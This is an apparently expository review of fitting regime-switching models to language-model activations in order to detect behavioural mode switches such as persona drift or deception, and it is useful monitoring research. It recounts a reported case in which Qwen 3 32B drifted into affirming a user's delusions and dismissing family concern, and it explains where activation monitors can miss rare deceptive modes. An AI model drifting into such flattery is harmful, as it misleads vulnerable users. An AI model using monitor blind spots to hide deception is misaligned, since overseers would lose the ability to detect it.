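# Detecting behavioral mode switches in language models with regime-switching models

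## What a behavioral mode switch is and how a switching model describes it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train most of the models the public uses to answer as a helpful assistant, but within one conversation a model can take on another persona, begin to refuse requests, or start to deceive the user. Each of these is a behavioral mode, a way of operating that shows in what the model does. A behavioral mode switch is a change from one mode to another.

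Regime-switching models come from economics and engineering. They describe a series of measurements as following one of a few simple rules at a time, with occasional jumps between them. Researchers have recently begun to fit these models to the internal activity of language models, and some hope the fitted models could detect a mode switch as it happens.

### A conversation that drifts

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test conversation about machine consciousness with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen's early replies hedged, denying both that it was aware in the way a person is and that it was only matching patterns. The user kept pushing, and by the time they mentioned that family members were worried, the replies had changed. Qwen assured the user that this was no loss of touch with reality and that the user was "touching the edges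 of something real". Later replies praised the user as a pioneer and dismissed the family's concern.

Lu and colleagues also measured the model's internal activity. They had prompted the model to answer a fixed set of questions, first as itself and then as each of 275 characters, and had taken the difference between its average activity as itself and its average activity in the roles. They call the direction of this difference the Assistant Axis. A high reading along the axis means that the activity resembles the default assistant's. In the conversation about consciousness, the reading fell as the user pushed, and it stayed low while the model gave the harmful replies.

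An engineer watching that reading at the company that runs the model would want to know whether the model has left its usual mode, and at which turn. An alarm raised while the replies still hedge could change what happens next, but after the remark about reality it would be too late for this user. The engineer would also want a probability, because the reading fluctuates in ordinary conversations too. Lu and colleagues suggest that projections onto their axis could serve as a real-time measure in deployment, but the engineer can't tell from the reading alone how low is too low, or whether a dip will last. A switching model offers a way to quantify both.

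### From text to a trajectory

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Individual entries have no special significance, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. This is one reason to look for meaning in directions, such as the Assistant Axis.

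An activation trajectory is the sequence of vectors recorded from one layer at successive points in the text. The points can be tokens, sentences or whole turns, and most researchers keep only a projection of each vector. Lu and colleagues average over all the tokens of a reply and keep one number per turn. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, take the last layer's vector at the end of each sentence and project it onto 40 directions. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, also record one vector per sentence but pass it through a small trained encoder. All three treat position in the text, rather than layer depth, as time. The spacing of the points limits how quickly any alarm can respond, and a trajectory with one point per turn cannot register a switch in the middle of a reply.

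### Modes, regimes and contexts

A regime is one of the K discrete states of a fitted switching model, each with its own linear dynamics. A reader can judge a language model's mode from a transcript, but identifying a regime requires the fitted switching model. Fitting to a different layer or with a different K changes the regimes, even though the language model's behavior stays the same.

A mode is also distinct from the context that provokes it. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four domains with three language models. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, whereas therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved them away from it. Because context and mode tend to occur together, it is easy to mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other. An alarm that responded to the topic of machine consciousness would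 have gone off in the Qwen conversation, but it would also go off in ordinary academic discussions of the topic.

In the same work, Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with identical user messages while clamping the model's activity so that its reading could not fall below a set level. This time the replies stayed measured and steered the user toward healthier behavior. A detector of contexts would treat the two runs alike, although only the original went wrong.

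A model's internal position does not fully determine its behavior either. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Prompts to play an angel and prompts to play a demon moved the model about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon prompts led to more harmful answers.

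Some authors use "regime" for both a behavioral mode and a state of the fitted model. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes that text generation has "regime structure", meaning stable behavioral modes that may be harder to leave than to enter, but concedes that the existing evidence does not establish this. Using one word for both is risky in detection work because it presupposes that the regimes of a fitted model correspond to behavioral modes, which has to be shown. If they do not correspond, the method fails, however well the model fits the data.

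Fitting the model does not ensure that its regimes match behavioral modes. The model is fitted to predict the next activation vector, so its regimes may instead reflect the stage of a calculation, the topic, or the layout of a list. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret their four regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together, and possibly as failure loops. Harrasse and colleagues also match their regimes to stages of reasoning. A persona could persist through all of those stages. Two modes can also share a regime if the activations follow the same linear rule with the same noise in both. The model then cannot detect a switch between them, no matter how much harm follows.

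### The models, step by step

The simplest member of the family is the hidden Markov model. At each step t the system is in a regime s(t), one of the numbers 1 to K, which nobody observes. The regime follows a Markov chain, meaning that its next value depends only on its present one:

P( s(t+1) = j | s(t) = i ) = T_ij

The observed vector z(t) is drawn from the current regime's distribution, for instance a Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k when s(t) = k. The diagonal entry T_ii is the persistence of regime i, the probability of remaining in that regime at the next step. Each stay in a regime with persistence p lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average.

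Harrasse and colleagues treat each sentence as one step and report an average persistence of 0.82 for a version of Llama 8B tuned for reasoning and 0.70 for the base model. Taken at face value, these figures give stays of between five and six sentences in the tuned model and a little over three in the base model under that formula. The drifted persona in the Qwen conversation lasted over several replies, so regimes that change every few sentences probably reflect something finer-grained than a persona.

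A hidden Markov model has a weakness for this kind of data: given the regime, each vector is independent of the one before. Activations are not like that. Carson and Reisizadeh found that a single linear map from one sentence's vector to the next already explained about half of the variance (an R² of 0.51). What that map failed to explain fell into several clusters, which led them to try several maps. Giving each regime its own map yields the Markov switching autoregression. When regime k is active,

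z(t+1) = A_k z(t) + b_k + ε(t), with ε(t) drawn from N(0, Σ_k)

Here A_k is a matrix, b_k is a fixed offset, and ε(t) is Gaussian noise whose covariance can also differ between regimes. If A_k shrinks distances, the regime pulls the trajectory toward a resting point, (I − A_k)⁻¹ b_k, where I is the identity matrix. Some papers use s(t) to select the rule for the step from t to t+1, and others use s(t+1). Here the choice only shifts the labels by one step.

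A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how such a model represents a drift. In regime 1, z(t+1) = 0.8 z(t) + 2 plus noise, and in regime 2, z(t+1) = 0.8 z(t) plus noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1. The reading z(t) tends toward 10 in regime 1 and toward 0 in regime 2. If the regime switches from 1 to 2 when the reading is 10, the next four values, ignoring noise, are 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. An abrupt switch can therefore produce a gradual fall, so the slow fall in the Qwen conversation is compatible with a discrete switch but does not prove one.

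If both regimes have a persistence of 0.95 and we start out certain of regime 1, Bayes' rule puts the probability of regime 2 at 0.28 after the first of those values, 0.76 after the second and 0.95 after the third. These are filtered probabilities, which use only the data up to the present step. Smoothed probabilities also use later data, so they suit a review afterward but not a live alarm. A plain threshold set three standard deviations below regime 1's usual level would be at 5, and the falling readings would cross it only at the fourth value. The number of steps between a switch and its alarm is the detection delay. The example favors the switching model, because the rules are known exactly and the two alarms may have different rates of false alarms, but it shows where an advantage could come from.

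### When the continuous state is hidden too

In many applications the quantity that follows the linear rules is itself out of sight. Radar, for example, gives only noisy positions of an aircraft. A switching linear dynamical system, or SLDS, adds a layer of measurement. The state z(t) evolves as before, but the observer sees only

y(t) = C z(t) + d + w(t)

where C and d translate the state into measurements and w(t) is measurement noise. The addition is costly. Murphy (1998), in *Switching Kalman Filters*, explains that exact inference has to track every possible history of regimes, and the number of histories multiplies by K at each step. Four regimes over fifty sentences give more than 10³⁰ of them, so practical methods approximate. If the observer sees z(t) directly, only the regime remains hidden, and the exact calculation becomes cheap. Murphy calls this special case a switching autoregression.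 Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, who study when data determine the parameters of such models, call it a Markov switching model and note a third name, the autoregressive hidden Markov model.

The distinction matters for the models that researchers have fitted to language models so far. Carson and Reisizadeh call theirs an SLDS, and Harrasse and colleagues refer to a switching dynamical system, but both models are strictly Markov switching autoregressions, because they treat the projected activations as observed and the regime is the only hidden variable. Carson and Reisizadeh write their equation for the change in the vector instead of its next value, but in the projected coordinates that is the same model with A_k equal to the identity plus their matrix.

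The simplification is easy to defend because a computer reads activations exactly, leaving no measurement noise to remove, but it has two drawbacks. Forty directions capture about half of the variance in Carson and Reisizadeh's main data, so the noise term has to absorb whatever the discarded half contributes to the next step. The vector at a sentence's last token may also partly reflect incidental wording, which an autoregression would treat as real movement but an SLDS could discount.

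### Switches that depend on where the trajectory is

In all of these models the regime changes by a roll of the dice whose odds depend only on the current regime. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, call this an open loop. If switches really happen whenever the state enters a certain region, an ordinary SLDS cannot learn it. Their recurrent version lets the odds depend on the state. With two regimes,

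P( s(t+1) = 1 | s(t) = i, z(t) ) = σ( R_i z(t) + r_i )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability, R_i holds the weights on the state and r_i is a constant. For more regimes they chain several such yes-or-no choices. They tried it on artificial data from a point that circles an oval track, with a different linear rule on each stretch. Data simulated from a fitted ordinary SLDS looked nothing like laps, because the lengths of its stays had no connection to the point's position. The recurrent model reproduced the circuit.

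Lu and colleagues conclude that in a conversation, a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and less on where the model was before. The message alone explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variance in position, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. A plain Markov chain describes this poorly because its switching probabilities don't depend on the user's message. Linderman and colleagues let outside inputs affect these probabilities, and a user's message could be one such input. The equations of Carson and Reisizadeh and of Harrasse and colleagues have no such term. Leaving it out could matter a good deal in a dialogue, but it matters little in a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, because users don't usually interrupt it.

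### Where the models come from

Engineers had formulated switching linear systems by 1970. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) presented the version best known in economics, which lets the parameters of an autoregression follow a hidden Markov chain and infers the shifts from the series itself. Applied to postwar US output, the method found recurrent shifts between positive and negative growth, which Hamilton proposed as an objective criterion for recessions. Economists could compare these regimes with an existing notion of recession. Anyone who fits the same model to activations similarly needs an independent record of when the mode changed.

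Machine learning researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. *Variational Learning for Switching State-Space Models* (Ghahramani and Hinton, 2000) combines hidden Markov models with linear dynamical systems to divide a series into regimes with roughly linear dynamics. In an earlier version described by Murphy, several linear processes run in parallel and the switch selects which one reaches the output. This differs from the models above, which have only one state and use the switch to change the rule it follows. Linderman and colleagues applied their recurrent version to the movements of professional basketball players and found patterns of behavior tied to places on the court.

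### What it offers over a probe

The standard tool for reading a property from activations is a probe, which is a classifier, usually linear, trained on labeled examples. The Assistant Axis is similar because Lu and colleagues built it from prompts that assigned roles and a second model's judgments of whether each answer played its role. The axis showed the fall in the Qwen conversation without a switching model, so a switching model is worth using only if it adds to what the axis shows.

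A switching model can be fitted to unlabeled trajectories, so it could find a regime for a mode that nobody had thought to label. This would help most with deception, where labeling an example requires knowing that the language model was deceiving. The fitted regimes are only numbered, though, so someone still has to compare them with transcripts to learn whether regime 3, for example, corresponds to a persona or a habit of writing lists.

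A switching model also uses change over time, because it scores the step from one vector to the next, whereas a probe scores each vector by itself. In the invented example, a reading of 6.4 can be an ordinary dip in regime 1 or the second step of a slide in regime 2. The probe gives both the same score, but the switching model gives them different regime probabilities because the preceding values differ. A running average of probe scores would recover part of this advantage with very little extra computation, so it is a fairer baseline than individual probe scores.

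## In what sense a language model switches among linear maps

A switching model describes an activation trajectory as following one linear rule at a time. Some neural networks work exactly this way, but that is little evidence that the regimes fitted to a language model correspond to mechanisms inside it. The network's own switches happen at nearly every token, and the maps they select take activations from one layer to the next rather than from one stretch of text to the next.

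### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. One of the simplest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU unit therefore acts as a gate, open when the sum is positive and closed otherwise. As long as no gate changes, the whole network computes a single linear map plus a constant.

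Consider a network with two inputs, two units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 1)

y = h₁ + 2h₂

At the input (2, 1) both gates are open, so y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 = 5. If x₁ falls below 1, the second gate closes and the formula becomes y = x₁ + x₂. At (0.5, 1) the output is 1.5, where the old formula would have given 0.5. The formulas agree at the boundary, so the output does not jump, but its sensitivity to x₁ drops from 3 to 1. With only the second gate open, y = 2x₁ − 2, and with both closed, y = 0.

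*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls the list of open and closed units an activation pattern and the set of inputs that produce it an activation region. Every region is convex, and the network computes one linear function on each. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) connects such networks to splines, which are functions assembled from simple pieces. Recent work, such as *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), still builds on this theory, in which a layer computes A_ω x + b_ω whenever x lies in region ω. This has the same form as a Markov switching model with regions in place of regimes, except that the input alone determines the region, with no hidden chain or noise.

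### Where a transformer departs from this

Transformers contain operations that no set of linear pieces reproduces exactly. Attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens, takes a weighted average whose weights are exponentials of products of activations, rescaled to add up to 1. Normalization divides a vector by its size, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. Many current models also use smooth activation functions such as Swish, which multiplies x by σ(x), a number strictly between 0 and 1, whereas ReLU multiplies x by exactly 0 or 1. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, interpret σ(x) as a probability of belonging to a region.

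An exact linear map is still available for any single input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes the attention weights, gates and divisors at their values for one input, which leaves only linear operations. For several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the frozen map reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million. However, the map holds only at the input it was computed for. For example, freezing one factor of x² at x = 3 gives the map 3x, which is correct at x = 3 but returns 9.3 instead of 9.61 at x = 3.1.

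The tangent at x = 3 gives a closer value, 9.6. For functions of many variables, the Jacobian takes the place of the tangent's slope. It is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a layer's Jacobian predicted the layer's response to perturbations of up to 10 percent with about 5 percent error. So a transformer layer is close to linear for small changes to its input.

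In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measured how much the Jacobian changes between inputs in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They computed 50 Jacobians at each layer and scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how closely their dominant output directions aligned. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle layers, where prompts about a single concept scored around 0.5. Early and late layers therefore apply much the same dominant map whatever the text, so any map specific to a mode is more likely to be in the middle layers.

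Some models do contain a hard switch. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with 125 billion parameters that uses 6 billion of them for each token. Anyone who runs such a model can read the routing directly instead of inferring it. But the router chooses again for every token, and each expert is nonlinear, so a route is neither a lasting state nor a single linear map. The routing record could still be a useful extra input to a detector.

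### One regime, very many regions

For a single layer of m units with n inputs and randomly chosen weights, Hanin and Rolnick give the number of regions as

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. The two-unit example has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 units, a plausible size for a language model, has more than 10³⁹⁰⁰.

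Depth could in principle add many more regions. A network with N units can have at most 2ᴺ, and *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tightens this limit. Hanin and Rolnick argue that typical networks have far fewer regions than such limits allow. They proved an upper bound on the average number of regions in a given volume that does not grow exponentially with depth. They also trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count was roughly half the square of the number of units, and it changed little during training. With thousands of input dimensions, the same formula still gives astronomical numbers.

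Balestriero and colleagues note that each token almost surely falls into its own region, so the network literally changes maps at every token. A fitted regime that lasts for several sentences must therefore cover many regions, and a model with four regimes must sort all the regions into four groups.

Large groups of neighboring regions could share nearly the same map, because neighbors differ in the state of only one unit, and in a layer of 16,000 units, switching one usually changes the map only slightly. But the fitting procedure does not search for these groups, and a group need not match a behavioral mode.

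The nearest thing to evidence comes from toxicity detection. Balestriero and colleagues computed seven statistics per layer, such as the average share of open gates and the distance to the nearest region boundary. A linear classifier trained on these statistics from Llama 2 7B separated toxic from non-toxic prompts with an AUC (the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic prompt above a random non-toxic one) of 99 percent, against 82 percent for the best existing detector they tried. Region statistics therefore carry information about content. However, many of the toxic examples were ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place, so the statistics may partly reflect the presence of an out-of-place sentence. They also describe the prompt, which is a context rather than a mode.

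A switching model can fit a system well even if the system doesn't switch. Linderman and colleagues fitted their recurrent model to simulated data from the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system that follows smooth equations without switches, and found that it approximated the dynamics well. The fitted regimes divided the nonlinear dynamics into roughly linear parts. Regimes fitted to a language model's activations could likewise be convenient approximations of dynamics that don't switch.

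A regime's matrix summarizes many different local responses, so it need not be accurate for any of them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines a tool that similarly averages a transformer's Jacobian over many prompts and tokens to get one linear map, and points out that a Jacobian describes responses only near the point where it is computed.

### Layers and tokens

The maps discussed so far take a vector from one layer to the next at a single token position. Several researchers treat this progress through the layers as time, and Skifstad and colleagues do so to steer a model's output. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built a 32-dimensional linear model of the layers for each prompt. They used it to predict how much a small push at each layer would change a final score for a concept such as toxicity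 or irony, then applied the pushes to the real network. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. These GPT-2 models are all tiny by current standards, and each linear model applies to only one prompt.

A mode switch happens between one token and a later one, or between turns, so this fit across layers, though impressive, is along the wrong axis for detecting one. Every token passes through the same layers in the same order, whether the model is being a helpful assistant or playing a demon, so the change of weights from layer 10 to layer 11 is part of the architecture.

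No fixed matrix maps the activation vector at one position in the text to the vector at the next. The vector for a new token starts from that token's embedding and picks up information from earlier positions through attention. The model also usually samples the token at random, so identical activations at the end of one sentence can lead to quite different activations at the end of the next. The matrix A_k that a switching model assigns to this step is a regression that summarizes which activations tend to follow which, and evidence that layers are nearly linear does not make it more accurate.

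### The Jacobian SLDS

The literal and statistical senses are much closer in a recurrent neural network. Such a network updates its state h at every step with the same function, h(t) = F(h(t−1), u(t)), where u(t) is the input. A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged under some constant input u*. Close to a fixed point, the Jacobian of F gives a linear rule for how the state moves. Researchers had used these rules to analyze trained networks, but it was unclear which fixed point to use for a given state, and errors built up when the rules were applied over many steps.

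Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, address both problems by training the recurrent network together with a switching model, which has its own state a(t). At each step the switching model does the following:

1. A small auxiliary network takes the previous state a(t−1) and returns an expansion point e(t), which should lie close to a fixed point of F.
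2. The model computes the Jacobians of F at e(t): J for the state and J_u for the input.
3. It updates its state to a(t) = e(t) + J (a(t−1) − e(t)) + J_u (u(t) − u*).

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four quantities. The first two are the task errors of the recurrent network and the switching model. The third is the squared distance between e(t) and F(e(t), u*), which pushes the expansion points toward true fixed points. The fourth is the squared distance between a(t) and h(t), which keeps the states of the two systems close.

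The expansion point acts as the regime because it selects the matrices. Nobody has to choose the number of regimes K, and the points can vary continuously. All the matrices are computed from the recurrent network's weights, so adding points adds no parameters. The model is less suited to detection because it is deterministic and gives no regime probabilities from which to raise an alarm. Smith and colleagues say that it is not easy to make probabilistic.

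The first synthetic task tested memory. Three channels each delivered −1, 0 or +1 at every step, and the network had to report the last nonzero value on each channel. The expansion points formed eight clusters, one for each combination of remembered values. On new trials, the switching model ran from start to finish with much less error than the older linearization method, even though the older method received the true previous state at every step. But part of the good fit came from joint training, which changed the recurrent network and made it easier to describe. Trained alone, the network solved the task with a different arrangement of fixed points, and joint training altered that arrangement even when it started from that network's weights.

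In the second task, the network received two noisy streams and a constant cue that indicated which one to add up. The expansion points formed two lines, one for each cue. The state moved along the relevant line as the total changed, and the other stream had almost no effect on the state. The switching model again cut the error substantially, and this time a network trained alone found essentially the same solution.

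This is the closer analogue of a behavioral mode, since one network operates in two ways depending on context. However, Smith and colleagues gave the switching model the cue as part of u*, so it did not have to infer the context. The method also does not always find switches. When fitted to recordings from 202 neurons of a monkey making reaching movements, it used a single linear system for all the movements.

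### What carries over to a transformer

The method requires a function F that maps a fixed-size state at one step to the state at the next. A standard transformer has no such function across tokens, because the number of keys and values it stores grows with the text. The method also requires training the network, which someone monitoring a finished model cannot do. An analyst could train a recurrent network to imitate recorded activation trajectories, but the fixed points would then be those of the recurrent network rather than the language model.

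Smith and colleagues ran their model forward over whole trials, which exposes errors that don't show up in one-step predictions. Researchers can test any switching model of activations in the same way.

Looped language models come closer to the update the method needs, because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the four models it studied converged to fixed points, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether such models should learn fixed points. The loops add depth at each token, so these fixed points describe how a model settles on its next token, whereas a persona has to last much longer.

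Hybrid models are more promising. In the Qwen Team's design, three of every four layers replace standard attention with a recurrent memory, a matrix S that the layer updates at each token:

S(t) = α(t) (I − β(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ) S(t−1) + β(t) k(t) v(t)ᵀ

The vectors k(t) and v(t) and the gates α(t) and β(t), which lie between 0 and 1, all come from the current token's activations. Given those, the update is linear in S. This linear map runs from token to token and changes with the text, but it varies continuously instead of jumping among K options.

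The recurrent memory seems to matter for behavioral modes. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two small hybrid models a context, then erased either the recurrent memory or the attention store before asking a question. With only the recurrent memory, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy at answering in the requested language but retrieved none of the stored values. With only the attention store, they retrieved most values but answered in the requested language about 1 percent of the time. Persona scores were three to five times higher when the recurrent memory survived.

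Erasing half of a model's memory is unnatural, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention store from one context with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first context and its language came from the second. They did not repeat this swap with personas, so the evidence that recurrent memory stores the persona is weaker than the evidence that it stores the language.

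## Turning activations into a sequence to model

Before fitting a switching model, an analyst has to turn each text into a sequence of short vectors. The analyst chooses how far apart to space the recorded points, which layer to read, whether to discard small movements, and how to reduce thousands of numbers per point to a few dozen. If these choices remove a mode from the data, no later fit can recover it. Carson and Reisizadeh, and Harrasse and colleagues, designed their pipelines for reasoning traces, and some of their choices are less suited to detecting personas or deception.

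### The step

Recording activations at every token gives the most data and the fastest alarm, but much of the movement between tokens comes from grammar and word choice. Carson and Reisizadeh found that the final-layer vector moved orders of magnitude further between sentence ends than between tokens. They take this as a sign that sentence steps capture shifts in meaning, but the size of the movement doesn't establish that, because a longer interval allows more movement of every kind.

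Harrasse and colleagues also record the activation at the last token of each sentence, because attention lets that token gather information from the rest of the sentence. When they instead averaged over all the tokens in each sentence of a reasoning trace, the regimes were less distinct and the predictions were worse. An average could still work better for a persona, which affects a whole reply, because averaging dilutes the effect of any single word.

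*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) splits reasoning into steps at blank lines and records the activations at the first token of each step. These activations are available before the model has written the rest of the step, which would help an alarm, but they depend heavily on the opening word. For one model and dataset, the activations for steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were separate from those for other steps. Such steps often open with a word like "Wait", so the separation may partly reflect vocabulary.

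Persistence also depends on the choice of step. If sentences average 25 tokens, a persistence of 0.82 per sentence corresponds to about 0.992 per token, so figures from pipelines with different steps are not comparable.

Longer steps also make sequences shorter. Carson and Reisizadeh's main dataset has about 9,800 trajectories but only 40,000 transitions, or roughly four per trajectory. A regime that lasts six sentences would rarely begin and end within a single trajectory.

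### The layer

Carson and Reisizadeh use the final layer, whose output determines the next token. Harrasse and colleagues argue against this choice because the vectors in late layers collapse into a few groups based on the token the model is about to predict. They also argue that the reasoning is not yet organized in early layers. They therefore select layer 22 of 32 in Llama 8B, 28 of 48 in Qwen 14B and 20 of 28 in Qwen 1.5B.

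Their main results do not follow this advice. The persistence figures for each dataset come from the last layer of each of these models and average to the headline values, including 0.82 and 0.70 for the two versions of Llama. If they are right about late layers, the long stays in these results could partly reflect which kind of token comes next.

Harrasse and colleagues also justify using the middle layers by showing that the fitted regimes look distinct and stable there. But choosing a layer because its regimes are clear does not help show that they correspond to anything. With some labeled conversations, an analyst could instead train a probe at every layer and choose the layer whose probe best identifies the mode in held-out conversations.

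### Small movements

To reduce jitter, Carson and Reisizadeh discard every transition in which the vector moves by 10 or less in normalized units. The remaining data are cleaner, but one would expect small movements while a model stays in a stable mode. If the analyst joins the remaining steps, stays in a mode look shorter than they were and the fitted persistence is too low. Cutting the trajectory at each gap avoids treating separated steps as consecutive, but leaves even shorter sequences.

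The filter can also hide a gradual drift. For example, if a reading fell from 10 to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and then 4.1, a filter that discards changes of 1.5 or less would keep the first two drops and discard the last two.

Rescaling does less damage. In their experiment on induced false beliefs, Carson and Reisizadeh subtracted the mean from each entry of the vector and divided by its standard deviation. This keeps a few entries with very large values from dominating the later analysis.

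### Principal components

Each regime has d² parameters in its matrix, d in its offset and d(d+1)/2 in its noise covariance, where d is the number of entries in each vector. At d = 2,048, a typical size for a small language model, the total is about 6.3 million per regime, far too many to estimate well from 40,000 transitions. At d = 40, the total is 2,460 per regime.

Carson and Reisizadeh use principal component analysis (PCA) for this reduction. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. They keep the first 40 components. Their switching model predicted held-out steps better with this projection (R² of 0.74) than without it (0.60).

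It is less clear what the 40 components retain. According to the main text, they hold about half of the variance of the vectors, but according to an appendix, it is half of the variance of the changes between sentences. The appendix also gives the relative size of the discarded part as 0.50. Variance scales with the square of size, so this would mean the components keep 75 percent of the variance. In the false-belief data, they held 87 percent.

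The choice between running PCA on activation vectors and running it on the changes between them affects detection. A persona that lasts for a whole conversation makes that conversation's vectors differ from those of other conversations, but it affects the changes mainly when it begins or ends.

The percentage of variance that the principal components retain does not show whether they preserve a mode. Suppose that two modes are equally common and each vector has two independent entries. The first entry varies with the topic and has a standard deviation of 10. The second averages +1 in one mode and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each mode. A threshold at zero on the second entry identifies the mode correctly 97.7 percent of the time. But that entry has a variance of 1.25, compared with 100 for the first, so keeping one principal component would preserve 98.8 percent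 of the variance and lose the mode entirely.

Rare modes are even easier to lose. Two modes whose averages lie a distance δ apart add p(1 − p)δ² to the variance, where p is the share of steps spent in one of them. In the example, this is 1 when p is 50 percent but only 0.04 when p is 1 percent. If a model deceives in only a small share of the recorded steps, deception will have little influence on the principal components.

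Gupta and Kumar tested for this mismatch in real activations in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*. They recorded layer 16 of a reasoning-tuned Llama 8B on 997 mathematics traces and compared the directions that PCA favors with those that discriminate between phases of reasoning. The rank correlation was −0.025 (p = 0.78), so a direction's variance was almost unrelated to how well it separated the phases.

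Gupta and Kumar conclude that standard dimensionality reduction systematically discards the phase signal. The correlation supports a slightly weaker claim, that choosing directions by variance preserves the signal about as well as choosing them at random. Some signal can survive by chance, and their second component did shift by a modest 0.29 standard deviations at phase boundaries. They studied phases of reasoning, so the loss could be larger or smaller for a persona.

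One remedy is to add a direction known to matter, such as the Assistant Axis, to the principal components, but this helps only with modes that someone has already labeled.

### An encoder trained on neighbors

Harrasse and colleagues replace PCA with CEBRA, a method that *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced for recordings of brain activity. CEBRA trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each recorded vector into a shorter one called an embedding. Training pulls chosen pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart. The user can choose the pairs by a label, such as an animal's position, or by time alone.

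Schneider and colleagues trained one version on time alone and another on position, using recordings from rats running along a 1.6-meter track. The two embeddings were similar, and the time-only one allowed more accurate predictions of the rat's position than PCA did. The task suits training on time alone well, since a rat is always close to where it was a moment ago.

For language models, Harrasse and colleagues also pair by time. Each sentence t has a positive example t⁺, which is an adjacent sentence from the same trace. The negative examples t⁻ are distant sentences from the same trace or sentences from other problems. With every embedding z scaled to length 1, the encoder minimizes

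L = −log [ exp(z(t)·z(t⁺)/τ) / ( exp(z(t)·z(t⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(z(t)·z(t⁻)/τ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the negatives. The dot product z(t)·z(t⁺) is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction in the square brackets is the probability of picking the true neighbor in a multiple-choice test.

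For example, suppose τ = 0.2 and there are two negatives, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the sentence. If the neighbor's similarity is also 0.1, each of the three has a probability of 1/3 of being picked, and the loss is log 3, or 1.10. If the neighbor's similarity is 0.9, its probability rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04.

This loss favors any feature that neighbors share and negatives lack, even if the feature has little variance. The encoder could therefore preserve a mode that PCA would drop, such as a persona that lasts for several sentences, but it could also preserve the topic of the problem. A persona that lasts for the whole conversation helps only to distinguish neighbors from negatives in other conversations, because distant sentences in the same conversation share it. The topic may distinguish those negatives equally well.

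The encoder can also create the persistence that the switching model then finds. Suppose only position changes steadily over a 30-sentence trace. Neighboring sentences have similar positions, so training strongly rewards the encoder for representing position. A switching model with five regimes could then divide the trace into five stretches of six sentences, about as long as the stays in the tuned Llama model, even though nothing had switched. This risk is realistic because the states Gupta and Kumar fitted did follow position, although they used no such encoder. Harrasse and colleagues address it with a control that trains the encoder on non-adjacent pairs.

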